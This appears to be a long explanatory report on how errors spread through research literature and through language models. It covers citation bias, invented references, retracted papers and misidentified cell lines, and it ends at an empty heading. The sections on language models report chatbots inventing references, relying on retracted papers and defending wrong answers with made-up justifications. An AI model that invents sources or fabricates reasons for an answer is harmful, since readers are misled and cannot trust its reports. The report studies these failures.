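Critical papers about β amyloid had little effect partly because hardly anyone cited them. In *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, Letrud and Hernes (2019) looked at frequently cited critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know they are being observed. The effect is named after experiments at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s. Jones (1992) reanalysed data from those experiments and found little or no sign of it. Letrud and Hernes read the articles that cited this critique or either of two others, Franke and Kaul (1978) and Wickström and Bendix (2000).

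| Critique | Citing articles read | Reject the effect | Neutral | Affirm the effect | Cite the critique as affirming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul | 277 | 17 | 63 | 197 | 189 |
| Jones | 140 | 18 | 19 | 103 | 60 |
| Wickström and Bendix | 196 | 5 | 23 | 168 | 155 |
| Total | 613 | 40 | 105 | 468 | 404 |

About three quarters of the articles affirmed the effect, and 86% of those cited the critique as if it also affirmed it. This is citation diversion on a much larger scale than in the β amyloid network. The most likely explanation is that many authors had not read the critique or had not understood it.

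Letrud and Hernes were fairly strict in their coding. They classified the articles independently, compared notes, and recorded any disagreement they could not settle as neutral. But they counted an article as affirming the effect if it merely treated the effect as something a study should guard against, even if it also mentioned the controversy. Most of the diversions are passing remarks of this kind. Franke and Kaul's paper is also an awkward case, because it is mainly a statistical analysis of the factory data and discusses the effect only briefly.

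Citations are also an imperfect sign of belief because a researcher whom Jones had convinced would probably stop worrying about the Hawthorne effect and have no occasion to mention it or cite Jones. Letrud and Hernes acknowledge that such readers could be the majority. Their study therefore can't show that the critiques failed to persuade people. It does show that a newcomer reading the articles that cite the critiques would find nearly twelve that affirm the effect for each one that rejects it. Letrud and Hernes suspect that the critiques may even have helped to spread the idea, though they had no comparison with what would have happened without the critiques. A formal retraction should be harder to misread than a critique.

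### How often papers misstate their sources

These studies show how badly citation can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because the claims weren't chosen at random. Greenberg picked a belief that was central to research on one disease, Puy and colleagues picked numbers that almost everyone in their field repeats, and Letrud and Hernes needed an idea that already had prominent critics.

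*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical publications with the sources cited for them. The studies covered about 32,000 quotations, which here means any statements attributed to a source. Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of how a single paper was quoted, because researchers might have chosen that paper for being misquoted.

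An estimated 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way, and 8.0% contain a major error, which usually means the source does not support the statement at all. In one example, authors made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error might be a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not improved since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s. It varies widely between studies, and a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

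Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, gave a much higher earlier estimate of the total error rate, 25.4%. The difference comes mostly from dividing the number of errors by the number of references, which exaggerates the rate because papers quote each reference about 1.56 times on average. When Baethge and Jergas corrected for this in the 28 older studies, the estimate fell to 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* made a similar correction, looked only at original research articles, and arrived at 14.5%.

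The claims that attracted special study do seem to be worse than average. Nine of Greenberg's 37 citations about the timing of β amyloid (24%) were dead ends, about three times the usual rate of major errors. But even the usual rate can make a long chain unreliable. If each citation independently has a 92% chance of being free of major error, a chain of three is sound 78% of the time and a chain of ten only 43% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because an author who copies a citation without reading the source also copies any error in it.

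### References to papers that do not exist

A dead-end citation leads to a real document, but some citations refer to papers that don't exist. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) reports that nearly 400 publications had cited "The art of writing a scientific article", a nonexistent paper in a nonexistent journal. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) reports that the count later passed 500. These citations all appeared before chatbots were in common use.

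Language models have made such references much easier to produce. A model that writes a reference without looking it up generates a plausible combination of authors, title and journal that may not correspond to any publication. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large databases. Some genuine references always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the study used the failure rate from before language models as a baseline and treated the excess as invented.

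By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal papers. It was 0.21% on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.39% on arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics and computing, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences. Extrapolating to the end of the year gives about 147,000 invented references in these four collections in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few among many real ones. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85% of their invented references remained after review.

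A separate audit by Topaz and colleagues, published in *The Lancet*, also found a steep rise. It identified invented references in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The audit's figures imply about one invented reference for every 320 papers in 2025, far fewer than the roughly one for every seven papers implied by Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central. Differences in method could explain much of the gap. The *Lancet* team compared each reference with the record for its stated identifier, then put the suspicious ones through several filters to remove false alarms, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. That approach should miss many invented references, whereas an estimate based on excess failures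 may include real references that are merely hard to find.

Counts that rely on automatic checking can be badly wrong. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew the result that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). When extracting references from PDF files, the software had joined identifiers to the text that followed and mistaken pieces of tables for references. None of the 939 citations it had flagged was invented. When İlter used the papers' source files instead and checked doubtful cases by hand, 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) appeared to be invented, 11 of them in two papers.

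Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of a real publication with details that do not belong to it. One gave the correct arXiv identifier for a well-known paper but a different list of authors and a longer title. Anyone who checked only the identifier would have found a real paper and accepted the reference.

Hand-checked counts at computing conferences are also small but rising. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

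Citing real papers for claims they do not support is a bigger problem than citing invented ones. The 8% rate of major quotation errors in medicine is about 30 times the rate of invented references in PubMed Central, although the two rates have slightly different denominators. An invented reference is also easy to remove, because no later work can depend on the contents of a nonexistent paper. But other authors may have relied on the sentence it was supposed to support, and deleting the reference does not settle whether that sentence is true.

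Once an invented reference is in print, other people can copy it, as they already do with faulty references to real papers. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.2 million citations at computing conferences and found 16 papers that cited one real paper, AugMix, under the same wrong title. The mistake probably came from a website's "cite" button, not a language model. In a survey by the same team, 39 of 94 researchers admitted to pasting reference entries without checking them.

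Search tools can make an invented reference look genuine. When Google Scholar finds a reference that it cannot match to a document, it may create an entry for the missing work and count citations to it. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* discusses one such entry, "Education governance and datafication", which had 43 citations although its supposed authors never wrote it. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT available at the time to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that had cited the invented reference. A paid version sometimes recognised the fake. Zhao and colleagues found that entries with citations but no matching document have become much more common since 2024.

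Repetition does not prove copying, however. Ben Williamson, one of the supposed authors, searched for the title after seeing it in a submitted manuscript. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) reports that the first match online listed different authors and a different journal. People who copy a reference usually keep its details, so the variation suggests that models may have invented similar references more than once. A study featured in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* supports this explanation. It describes such references as predictable recombinations of real names, journals and keywords. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, though Tay doubts that the dates are reliable.

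Nobody has yet measured how often later authors copy references that a model invented. The main count by Zhao and colleagues is poorly suited to measuring this because it treats a title as genuine if several papers already cite it, so it leaves out the invented references that have spread furthest. İlter proposes using chimeric references to trace this copying. Two authors are unlikely to independently make up the same odd combination of title, names and identifier, so a second appearance would be good evidence that one had copied from the other.

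## What happens to later work when a source is retracted

A journal *retracts* a paper by publicly withdrawing it, usually because of fraud, a serious error or doubts about the data. Unlike an invented reference, a retracted paper has contents that later work can build on. Researchers can see who keeps using the paper after it is retracted and, in some fields, recalculate later results without it. Retraction is an imperfect experiment because journals don't choose papers at random and most papers lose readers with age anyway.

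### Citations after retraction

Few authors who cite a retracted paper mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, searched about two million free articles for passages citing the 7,813 papers that the biomedical database PubMed listed as retracted in 2020. They found 13,252 such passages in articles published after the calendar year of the retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged it. To find acknowledgements, they searched the citing sentence and the five sentences on either side for words such as "retract", looked for citations of the retraction notice, and checked the matches by hand. This method could miss a remark elsewhere in the article, but most earlier counts were also below 8%.

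The exceptions are mostly notorious papers. *The Lancet* fully retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 360 (72%) of the 502 works that cited it between 2011 and 2018 noted the retraction. This suggests that authors usually mention a retraction if they know about it, and that most authors who cite less famous retracted papers do not know. Poor labelling may be one reason. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that only 98 of 120 retracted papers were clearly labelled as retracted on at least one public version.

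It is harder to tell how much retraction reduces citation. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that 621 of 792 papers were still cited after retraction, and that 238 received more citations after it than before. It concludes that retraction was not associated with fewer citations, partly because the median number of later citations rose from 1 at six months to 23 at 66 months. But that count is cumulative, so it could not fall even if retraction reduced citation. Many of the papers may also have had little time to collect citations before retraction, since more than half of the retractions in Hsiao and Schneider's data came within two years of publication. Hsiao and Schneider cite a fairer comparison of 250 papers over equal periods before and after retraction. Citations fell for 240 of them, although ordinary ageing may explain some of that fall.

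Citation counts also miss indirect use of a retracted paper. Hsiao and Schneider discuss a case study of 35 papers that described a retracted paper's methods or results after its retraction. Another 161 papers cited those 35, and 23 of the 161 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. A reader who checked every reference in those 23 papers against a list of retractions would not find the retracted paper.

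### Recalculating medical evidence

A citation shows that an author mentioned a paper, but not whether the author's conclusions depend on it. In medicine, a *systematic review* gathers the studies on a question and often includes *meta-analyses*, each of which averages the results for one outcome, giving more precise studies more weight. Anyone with the data can test how much an average depends on a study by removing that study and repeating the calculation.

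For the VITALITY project, described in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found that 312 of them had entered 4,095 meta-analyses in 847 systematic reviews. They reproduced 3,902 of the published results exactly, then recalculated each one without the retracted trials.

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
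|---|---|
| The effect reversed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

The percentages account for many meta-analyses sharing a trial or coming from the same review. About four in five results therefore kept both their direction and their significance.

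The odds of a reversal were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses of ten trials as in those of twenty or more. To see why, suppose that a retracted trial found that a drug improved a health score by 8 points, while every sound trial found that it lowered the score by 1. In a meta-analysis of four equally weighted trials, the average is (8 − 3)/4, or 1.25, so the drug appears to help. Without the retracted trial, the average is −1. In a meta-analysis of twenty equally weighted trials, the average is (8 − 19)/20, or −0.55, and removing the retracted trial changes the size of the effect but not its direction. Results about harms reversed more often than results about benefits (11.6% against 8.0%). Harms are rarer events, so estimates of them are less precise, and fewer trials report them.

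A change in significance is weaker evidence that the retracted trial had misled anyone, because removing data makes any estimate less certain. If six equally precise trials all find the same effect, with a combined *p*-value of 0.036, removing one raises the *p*-value to about 0.055, above the usual threshold of 0.05, even though that trial agreed with the others. Reversals in the direction of the effect were about as common in meta-analyses that contained trials with data problems (8.5%) as in those whose trials journals had retracted for other reasons (8.0%). The recalculation therefore seems mainly to measure how much a result depended on a trial, whether or not the trial was wrong. Removing a randomly chosen sound trial from each meta-analysis would give a useful baseline.

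In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial, so no results remained to average. Xu and colleagues treat these meta-analyses as substantially affected. These 205 could account for most of the 218 meta-analyses in which both direction and significance changed. They are the clearest cases of entrenchment in the study, because no adjustment can restore the result and someone would have to run new trials.

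Clinical guidelines are the next step in the chain. The 218 meta-analyses came from 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents used evidence from those reviews. Their recommendations are not necessarily wrong, because a guideline can cite a review without using the affected result. For example, one review compared two drugs for nausea after surgery. Removing the retracted trials left only 3 of its 19 trials on that outcome, and the apparent difference between the drugs disappeared, but the guideline that cited the review had not used this result.

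Another review compared two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene, by the number of dominant egg follicles they produced. It found no clear difference across all four trials, but excluding the one retracted trial gave a small, statistically significant difference of 0.2 follicles. A 2019 guideline that used the review advised against using drugs of letrozole's type on their own because they offered no benefit over clomiphene. The difference may be too small to affect a couple's chance of having a child, in which case the advice could stand. Someone who knows the field would have to decide, and doing this for 157 documents would take a lot of work.

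In other recalculations, how often results change varies widely. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* describes a study of 229 meta-analyses in which removing retracted work made no significant difference, and another of 22 in which it changed more than half. It also mentions a meta-analysis of ivermectin for COVID-19 in which removing two publications eliminated an apparent reduction in deaths. Researchers may well have recalculated some of the smaller sets because they already suspected problems. VITALITY is a better guide to what usually happens because it started from a broad search for retracted trials.

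### Why most conclusions survive

Meta-analyses can survive a retraction partly because they combine several studies. In the typical affected meta-analysis, only one in six studies was a retracted trial, so the rest could still support the conclusion, as S4 supports claim C4 in the market example. This protection depends on the remaining studies being independent. A fault in one laboratory's methods, for example, could have undermined all four experimental papers behind the β amyloid belief.

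Most citing articles rely much less on the retracted paper than a meta-analysis does. Of the passages Hsiao and Schneider found that cited a paper after its retraction, about 61% were in introductions or discussions and only 5% were in methods sections, although they could not classify another fifth. In 79% of cases, the citing article mentioned the retracted paper only once. These citations still amplify the retracted claim, but many authors could probably correct their article by deleting one sentence and changing nothing else.

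VITALITY's figure of one in five therefore covers only later work that used a trial's numbers in a calculation, not citations in general. More than three quarters of the retracted trials never entered any of the meta-analyses in the study. On the other hand, a research group that spends years developing a treatment from a single false finding has no other trials to rely on, as a meta-analysis does, and recalculating meta-analyses would not detect the group's loss.

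### Misidentified cell lines

Sometimes many papers rest on a false claim, and nobody retracts them. This has happened with *cell lines*, populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory, so researchers can share and use them for decades. Vigorous cells from one line can get into another and take over, or people can mislabel samples. As a result, a paper about lung cancer may actually describe liver cancer. Biologists have known about the problem since the 1960s. The most common contaminant is HeLa, a line of human cervical cancer cells.

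Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, used a register of 451 misidentified cell lines for which no genuine stock is known to exist. They found 32,755 articles that named one of these lines in the title, abstract or keywords, or that cited the paper announcing the line. This is a little under 0.8% of the literature on cells. Up to 10% of these articles may be false matches, but the search also missed articles that name the line only in the main text. More than half of the articles found date from 2000 or later, and the yearly number was still growing.

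These articles had received more than 500,000 citations. Horbach and Halffman estimate that the papers citing them could amount to about 10% of all research on cells. Many of the citations will be as incidental as those to retracted papers, so the error may have affected fewer papers than this.

Three cell lines picked at random show how the error affects individual studies. Biologists had described one of them, ALVA-31, as a new prostate cancer line, but in 2001 it turned out to be an existing one, PC-3. Twenty later articles still used it, and only two articles mentioned the mistake. One team repeated its ALVA-31 experiments on PC-3 cells to check that the effect was not specific to one cell type, but the check was worthless because both lines were the same cells. A finding about prostate cancer in general might still hold despite this mistake.

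Changing the name repairs less in the other two cases. JCA-1, supposedly another prostate cancer line, came from a bladder cancer, and only 3 of the 18 articles published after the discovery showed awareness of it. A group of lines that biologists had taken for cells of the thymus, an immune organ, came from a liver cancer. Of the 15 most recent articles citing the paper that introduced these lines, 13 used them as thymus cells without comment. The measurements in those articles may be accurate, but they are not evidence about the thymus because the cells came from a different organ.

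Horbach and Halffman oppose retracting all of this work. Almost all the errors were honest, some researchers had written more than a hundred of the affected articles, and data from the wrong cells can still be useful to someone who knows what the cells are. They propose a short notice on each article giving the true identity of the cells, so that experts can judge which conclusions still hold. A conclusion may well hold if the experiment only needed human cells that would grow. They also recommend keeping a record of each cell line's origin, the tests of its identity and the experiments that used it, so that people can find the affected work when a line turns out to be false.

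Announcing that cell lines are misidentified has done little by itself to stop researchers using them. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* searched for articles that used eight cell lines thought to come from a cancer of the upper throat, all of which were contaminated with HeLa cells. The number of these articles and the number of citations to them both kept increasing after the official announcement.

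### Three proofs withdrawn in a day

Withdrawal can be much faster when one organisation publishes both the flawed work and the work that depends on it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

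In VITALITY, by comparison, the median retracted trial had been in print for 21 months, and a quarter for more than seven years. OpenAI had several advantages over a medical journal. It did not need to persuade other authors or editors to act. Mathematicians normally state which earlier results a proof uses, which makes it easier to identify the work that depends on a result. Hardly anyone outside the company would have had time to build on the manuscripts.

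Some errors in proofs can be repaired without withdrawing the paper. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note that 14 other manuscripts in the release needed repairs, which they describe as normal in frontier mathematics. If the repaired proof establishes the same theorem, a later paper that uses only the theorem needs no change, but one that borrows a construction from the proof may need revision.

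### Warnings and alerts

When papers by many authors in many journals have used a retracted source, someone has to tell those authors. A warning at the time of writing could have helped with only some of the 847 affected reviews in VITALITY. Of these, 38% appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted. Their authors could in principle have found out by checking a database, although some would have submitted the review before the retraction, since publication often takes several months. The other 62% appeared before any of their trials had been retracted, so no check by their authors could have found a retraction, and someone would have had to go back to those reviews later.

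Writers can already check for retracted sources fairly easily as they work. The reference manager Zotero, for example, compares users' libraries with the Retraction Watch database and flags matches. Xu and colleagues recommend that reviewers search several databases and decide in advance how to handle retracted trials. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* adds that librarians can design searches that identify retracted work, but that review teams often don't make enough use of them.

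Correcting work after publication is much less common. Only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction, according to an earlier study cited in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. Some services alert researchers when a paper they have cited is retracted, but the researchers must still redo the analysis and persuade a journal to publish a correction. They may also have to do this more than once. Xu and colleagues noticed that the organisation Cochrane, which regularly updates its reviews, had removed retracted trials from some of them, only for journals to retract more of the included trials later.

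Alerts that compare reference lists with a database also detect only direct citations of retracted papers. They would miss the 23 papers in the case study that used a retracted paper's information through an intermediate source. To find those, an alert would have to follow the citation chain and distinguish papers that depend on the retracted work from papers that only mention it.

Journals can stop some cell line errors before they enter the literature. *Cell line authentication* describes a check of 747 manuscripts under consideration for peer review, which reported data on 4,138 human cell lines. About 65% of the manuscripts arrived without valid proof of the cells' identity. The check found 216 misidentified lines (5.2%), and 126 of these were on record as having no known genuine stock, so looking up their names would have caught them. When a line exists in both genuine and false versions,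 someone has to test the cells.

### Language models and retracted papers

Chatbots add another way for retracted findings to reach readers. A language model may have learned from a paper before its retraction, or from a copy that isn't marked as retracted. A search tool can also retrieve an unmarked copy. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) points out that it can also retrieve a Wikipedia page that relies on the paper.

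*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with one question about each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) based its answer on a retracted paper in 74 cases, Grok 3 in 53, and DeepSeek in one. DeepSeek's low count doesn't show that it recognised retractions, because a chatbot can't rely on a paper it never finds, and ChatGPT was also the best of the three at identifying the paper behind a question. All the questions came from retracted papers, so the counts don't measure how often an ordinary user would receive such an answer.

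A smaller test by some of the same researchers gave a lower rate. They asked ChatGPT (again GPT-4o) questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. It referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, with five tasks that ranged from giving an overview of a topic to answering direct questions about a paper. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, handled 8 of the 15 papers correctly. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which their makers market for scientific work, did not give a fully correct set of answers for any paper. Access to research papers is evidently not enough if the tool doesn't also check whether they have been retracted. The tools were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated their questions,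 Consensus gave a conflicting answer about a quarter of the time.

These tests used small samples, and developers have since replaced the models, so the rates may be out of date. An agent that can search the web can also look up each paper in a retraction database before using it, which is simpler than training it to remember which papers journals have retracted. It has to do this before a summary omits the reference.

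## Experiments on one model reading its own mistakes

An agent that checks every source can still be misled by text it wrote itself. A language model predicts one token at a time from everything in its context, including its own earlier output. Nothing in this procedure marks which earlier statements were mistakes. If the text so far states that a number is not prime, a likely continuation is a reason why it isn't, even if the number is prime. Training can teach a model to stop and check, so experiments are needed to measure how much harm its own mistakes do.

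### False answers and false reasons

The term *snowballing* comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. More than 95% of the time, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 began their replies with "yes" or "no", before working through any of the steps. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%.

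The models followed every wrong answer with a justification. GPT-4, for example, said that the prime number 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) The researchers then opened a new conversation and asked the same model about the justification alone, for example whether 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models could therefore have avoided most of these claims, but made them because they fitted an answer already given. The percentages may somewhat overstate the models' ability to recognize their errors. A prime has no factors other than 1 and itself, so "no" is the right reply to every check on the prime-number questions, and a model inclined to say no would score well without checking anything.

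Adding "Let's think step by step" to each question made the models reason before they answered. They then got every senator question right and made mistakes on at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions. The remaining errors still snowballed, but from a false step in the reasoning instead of a hasty "no". About 95% of GPT-4's wrong answers contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

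### A running sum with planted mistakes

A snowballed claim supports an earlier error. In self-conditioning, earlier errors also make a model worse at new work that doesn't require them. Sinha and colleagues measured this effect with a running-sum task. On each turn, the model is given one of 100 common words, looks up that word's number (between −99 and 99) in a dictionary, and adds it to the total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

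The experiments used two families of open models, Qwen3 from Alibaba and Gemma3 from Google, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping track of a total.

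The models' accuracy per turn also fell as the run went on. Self-conditioning accounts for only part of this decline. Even when Sinha and colleagues gave the models an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 because the context was longer.

Larger models overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier mistakes. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as it contained more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern their context contains, including a pattern of mistakes.

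The reasoning models that avoided self-conditioning were Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before each reply. Developers trained them to do this by rewarding correct answers. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same result. The training may have made the models favor correct answers over likely continuations. Another possible explanation is that the software deletes the reasoning from previous turns, so the models start afresh each time. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which fits this second explanation. If it is right, a mistake within the current reasoning could still cause further errors, because the model can't start afresh halfway through.

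Other remedies worked less well:

- **Self-checking.** When the prompt told Gemma3 to recheck the total before each update, accuracy improved at first. The checks then filled up its context, and accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 in thinking mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.
- **Voting.** Taking the most common of several answers at each turn helped only slightly.
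- **Trimming the history.** Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns helped a lot. This works because the next total depends only on the last total and the dictionary. An agent writing a report may need something it read 80 turns ago.

Trimming also leaves inherited errors in place, because a wrong last total stays in the context.

Serval (2026) tested an inherited error of this kind in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a series of records and numbered each one. In 20 runs of 400 steps, it never miscounted. Serval then added ten to the count once, partway through each run. About 20 steps later, all 20 runs were still off by ten, although the model had correctly added one at every step. When Serval put a short note with the true count before each message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

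The note worked where self-checking had failed because it supplied the correct value from outside, so the model didn't have to work it out again from a long history. Extra context did not help in general. A block of irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in all 20 runs, and so did a list of the record codes seen so far, meant to help with another part of the task.

These tasks are artificial, and self-conditioning is harder to recognise in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures. But an agent may make the same mistake twice because the same thing was difficult both times, rather than because it was copying itself.

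### Whether larger models snowball more

The same ambiguity affects *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), which argues that errors snowball faster in bigger models. Qwen3 models, again with thinking off, wrote long factual answers on 401 topics. Another model, Claude, split each answer into separate claims and searched the web for support. Chakrabarti then compared how often a claim was unsupported, or "false" for short, after a true claim and after a false one.

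| Model size (parameters) | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

All of these figures come from the same sample of answers, each containing at least one true and one false claim, so the columns can be compared fairly. Chakrabarti used this sample to exclude topics that a model had learned completely or not at all.

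The argument that bigger models snowball faster rests on *relative risk*, the ratio of the error rate after a false claim to the error rate after a true one. The *absolute* increase in risk, the difference between the two rates, hardly changes between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The ratio keeps growing over that range because the error rate after a true claim keeps falling. The smallest model could not have had a high ratio because it was wrong 74% of the time after a true claim. Even if it were always wrong after a false one, its ratio would be only 1.35.

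Larger models are also less likely to go wrong after either kind of claim, so their answers contain fewer errors. If each claim depended only on the one before it, a false claim would start a streak averaging five false claims in the smallest of the four models and two in the largest. But in larger models, a false claim is a stronger sign that the next one will be false too, compared with the model's usual accuracy.

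The choice of sample pushes the ratio down somewhat. For example, an answer with two claims is included only if one is true and the other false, so it cannot contain two false claims in a row. Including all answers raises the ratio from 1.28 to 2.85, but part of that increase reflects how much the models knew about each topic.

Difficulty can also vary within an answer. A model might have learned about a scientist's discoveries but not the details of their childhood, and its false claims about the childhood would then appear together without one causing the next. Chakrabarti tried to test causation by using a larger model to adjust the smaller model's word choices between a false claim and the next claim. This prevented 21 to 60% of the second errors, so many of them were avoidable. But the first false claim stayed in the text throughout, so the test can't show how much harm that claim did.

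The table covers models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the paper's other analyses include models of up to 32 billion. Leading companies' models are probably far larger and normally reason before answering, so the trend may not hold for them.

### Moving a mistake out of the model's own reasoning

Zhang and colleagues' models often rejected a claim in a new conversation after defending it in the original one. The new conversation differed in several ways, including the wording of the question and all the surrounding text. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) made a much smaller change in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They kept every character of a false claim the same but changed its role label. Chat software uses these labels to mark each piece of text as, for example, a user's message, a tool's result or the model's own reasoning.

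The researchers began with models' correct solutions to arithmetic and logic problems and inserted a false step into the reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96. They kept only the problems on which the model continued without correcting the error, then asked it to check its reasoning for mistakes. In some versions, the false step appeared only in the model's reasoning, while in others a copy also appeared as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in the system's memory.

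In ten of 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems each, the most effective new label significantly raised the rate of explicit correction, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, never pointed out the false arithmetic step when the step appeared only in its own reasoning, but did so 87% of the time when the step was also in memory. Repetition alone did not explain the gain, since a second copy of the claim inside the reasoning raised Qwen2.5-72B's correction rate only from 17% to 23%, whereas a copy in memory raised it to 70%. Models trained to reason usually had less room to improve because they already corrected more of the mistakes. In a small extra test, DeepSeek-R1 corrected every mistake under every label.

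The change in final-answer accuracy was not statistically significant for either model, though. With the false step only in their reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B still reached the right final answer 77% and 70% of the time, usually without mentioning the mistake. With a copy in memory, the figures were 80% and 57%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between bypassing a corrupted step, correcting it openly, and carrying the error forward. Relabelling seems mostly to have turned silent bypasses into open corrections.

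A bypass is good enough for someone who only wants the answer to one question, but in a pipeline it leaves "5 × 16 = 96" in the record, where a summary or a later agent can pick it up. Explicit correction is therefore useful even if it doesn't improve the immediate answer. Chen and colleagues knew which claim to relabel because they had planted it, but in practice someone would first have to identify the suspect claim.

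A false claim from outside the model can also lower its accuracy substantially. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro problems to solve after showing them a wrong solution. When the wrong solutions appeared as the model's own earlier replies, accuracy fell by an average of 36% in coding and 37% in geometry. When a user suggested the wrong solution, accuracy fell by 45% and 39%. The coding problems were ones each model had already failed once, so the drop might be smaller on easier problems.

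The two experiments gave the models different reasons to pay attention to the claim. Chen and colleagues asked the model to look for mistakes, while the user in Nam and colleagues' experiment said they thought the wrong answer was correct and didn't ask for it to be checked. Chen and colleagues' results also changed when they changed their instructions. A label can help a model reject a claim, but not if the instructions tell the model to trust the claim. Qwen2.5-72B normally adopted a false claim from memory about 3% of the time, but this rose to 70% when the prompt told it to treat memory as true and not verify it.

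Nam and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with the finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers. However, they limited its reasoning to 2,048 tokens, which may have been too little. The kind of error probably matters too. In the running sum, an old wrong total is not a possible answer for the new total, so a model that reasons has little reason to copy it, whereas Nam and colleagues' wrong solutions answered the same question the model was about to face. Seven smaller models often repeated those wrong answers. After they were shown the same wrong choice five times on a multiple-choice science test, that choice made up between 65% and 94% of their errors, compared with about 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random.

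### Recovering from a bad start

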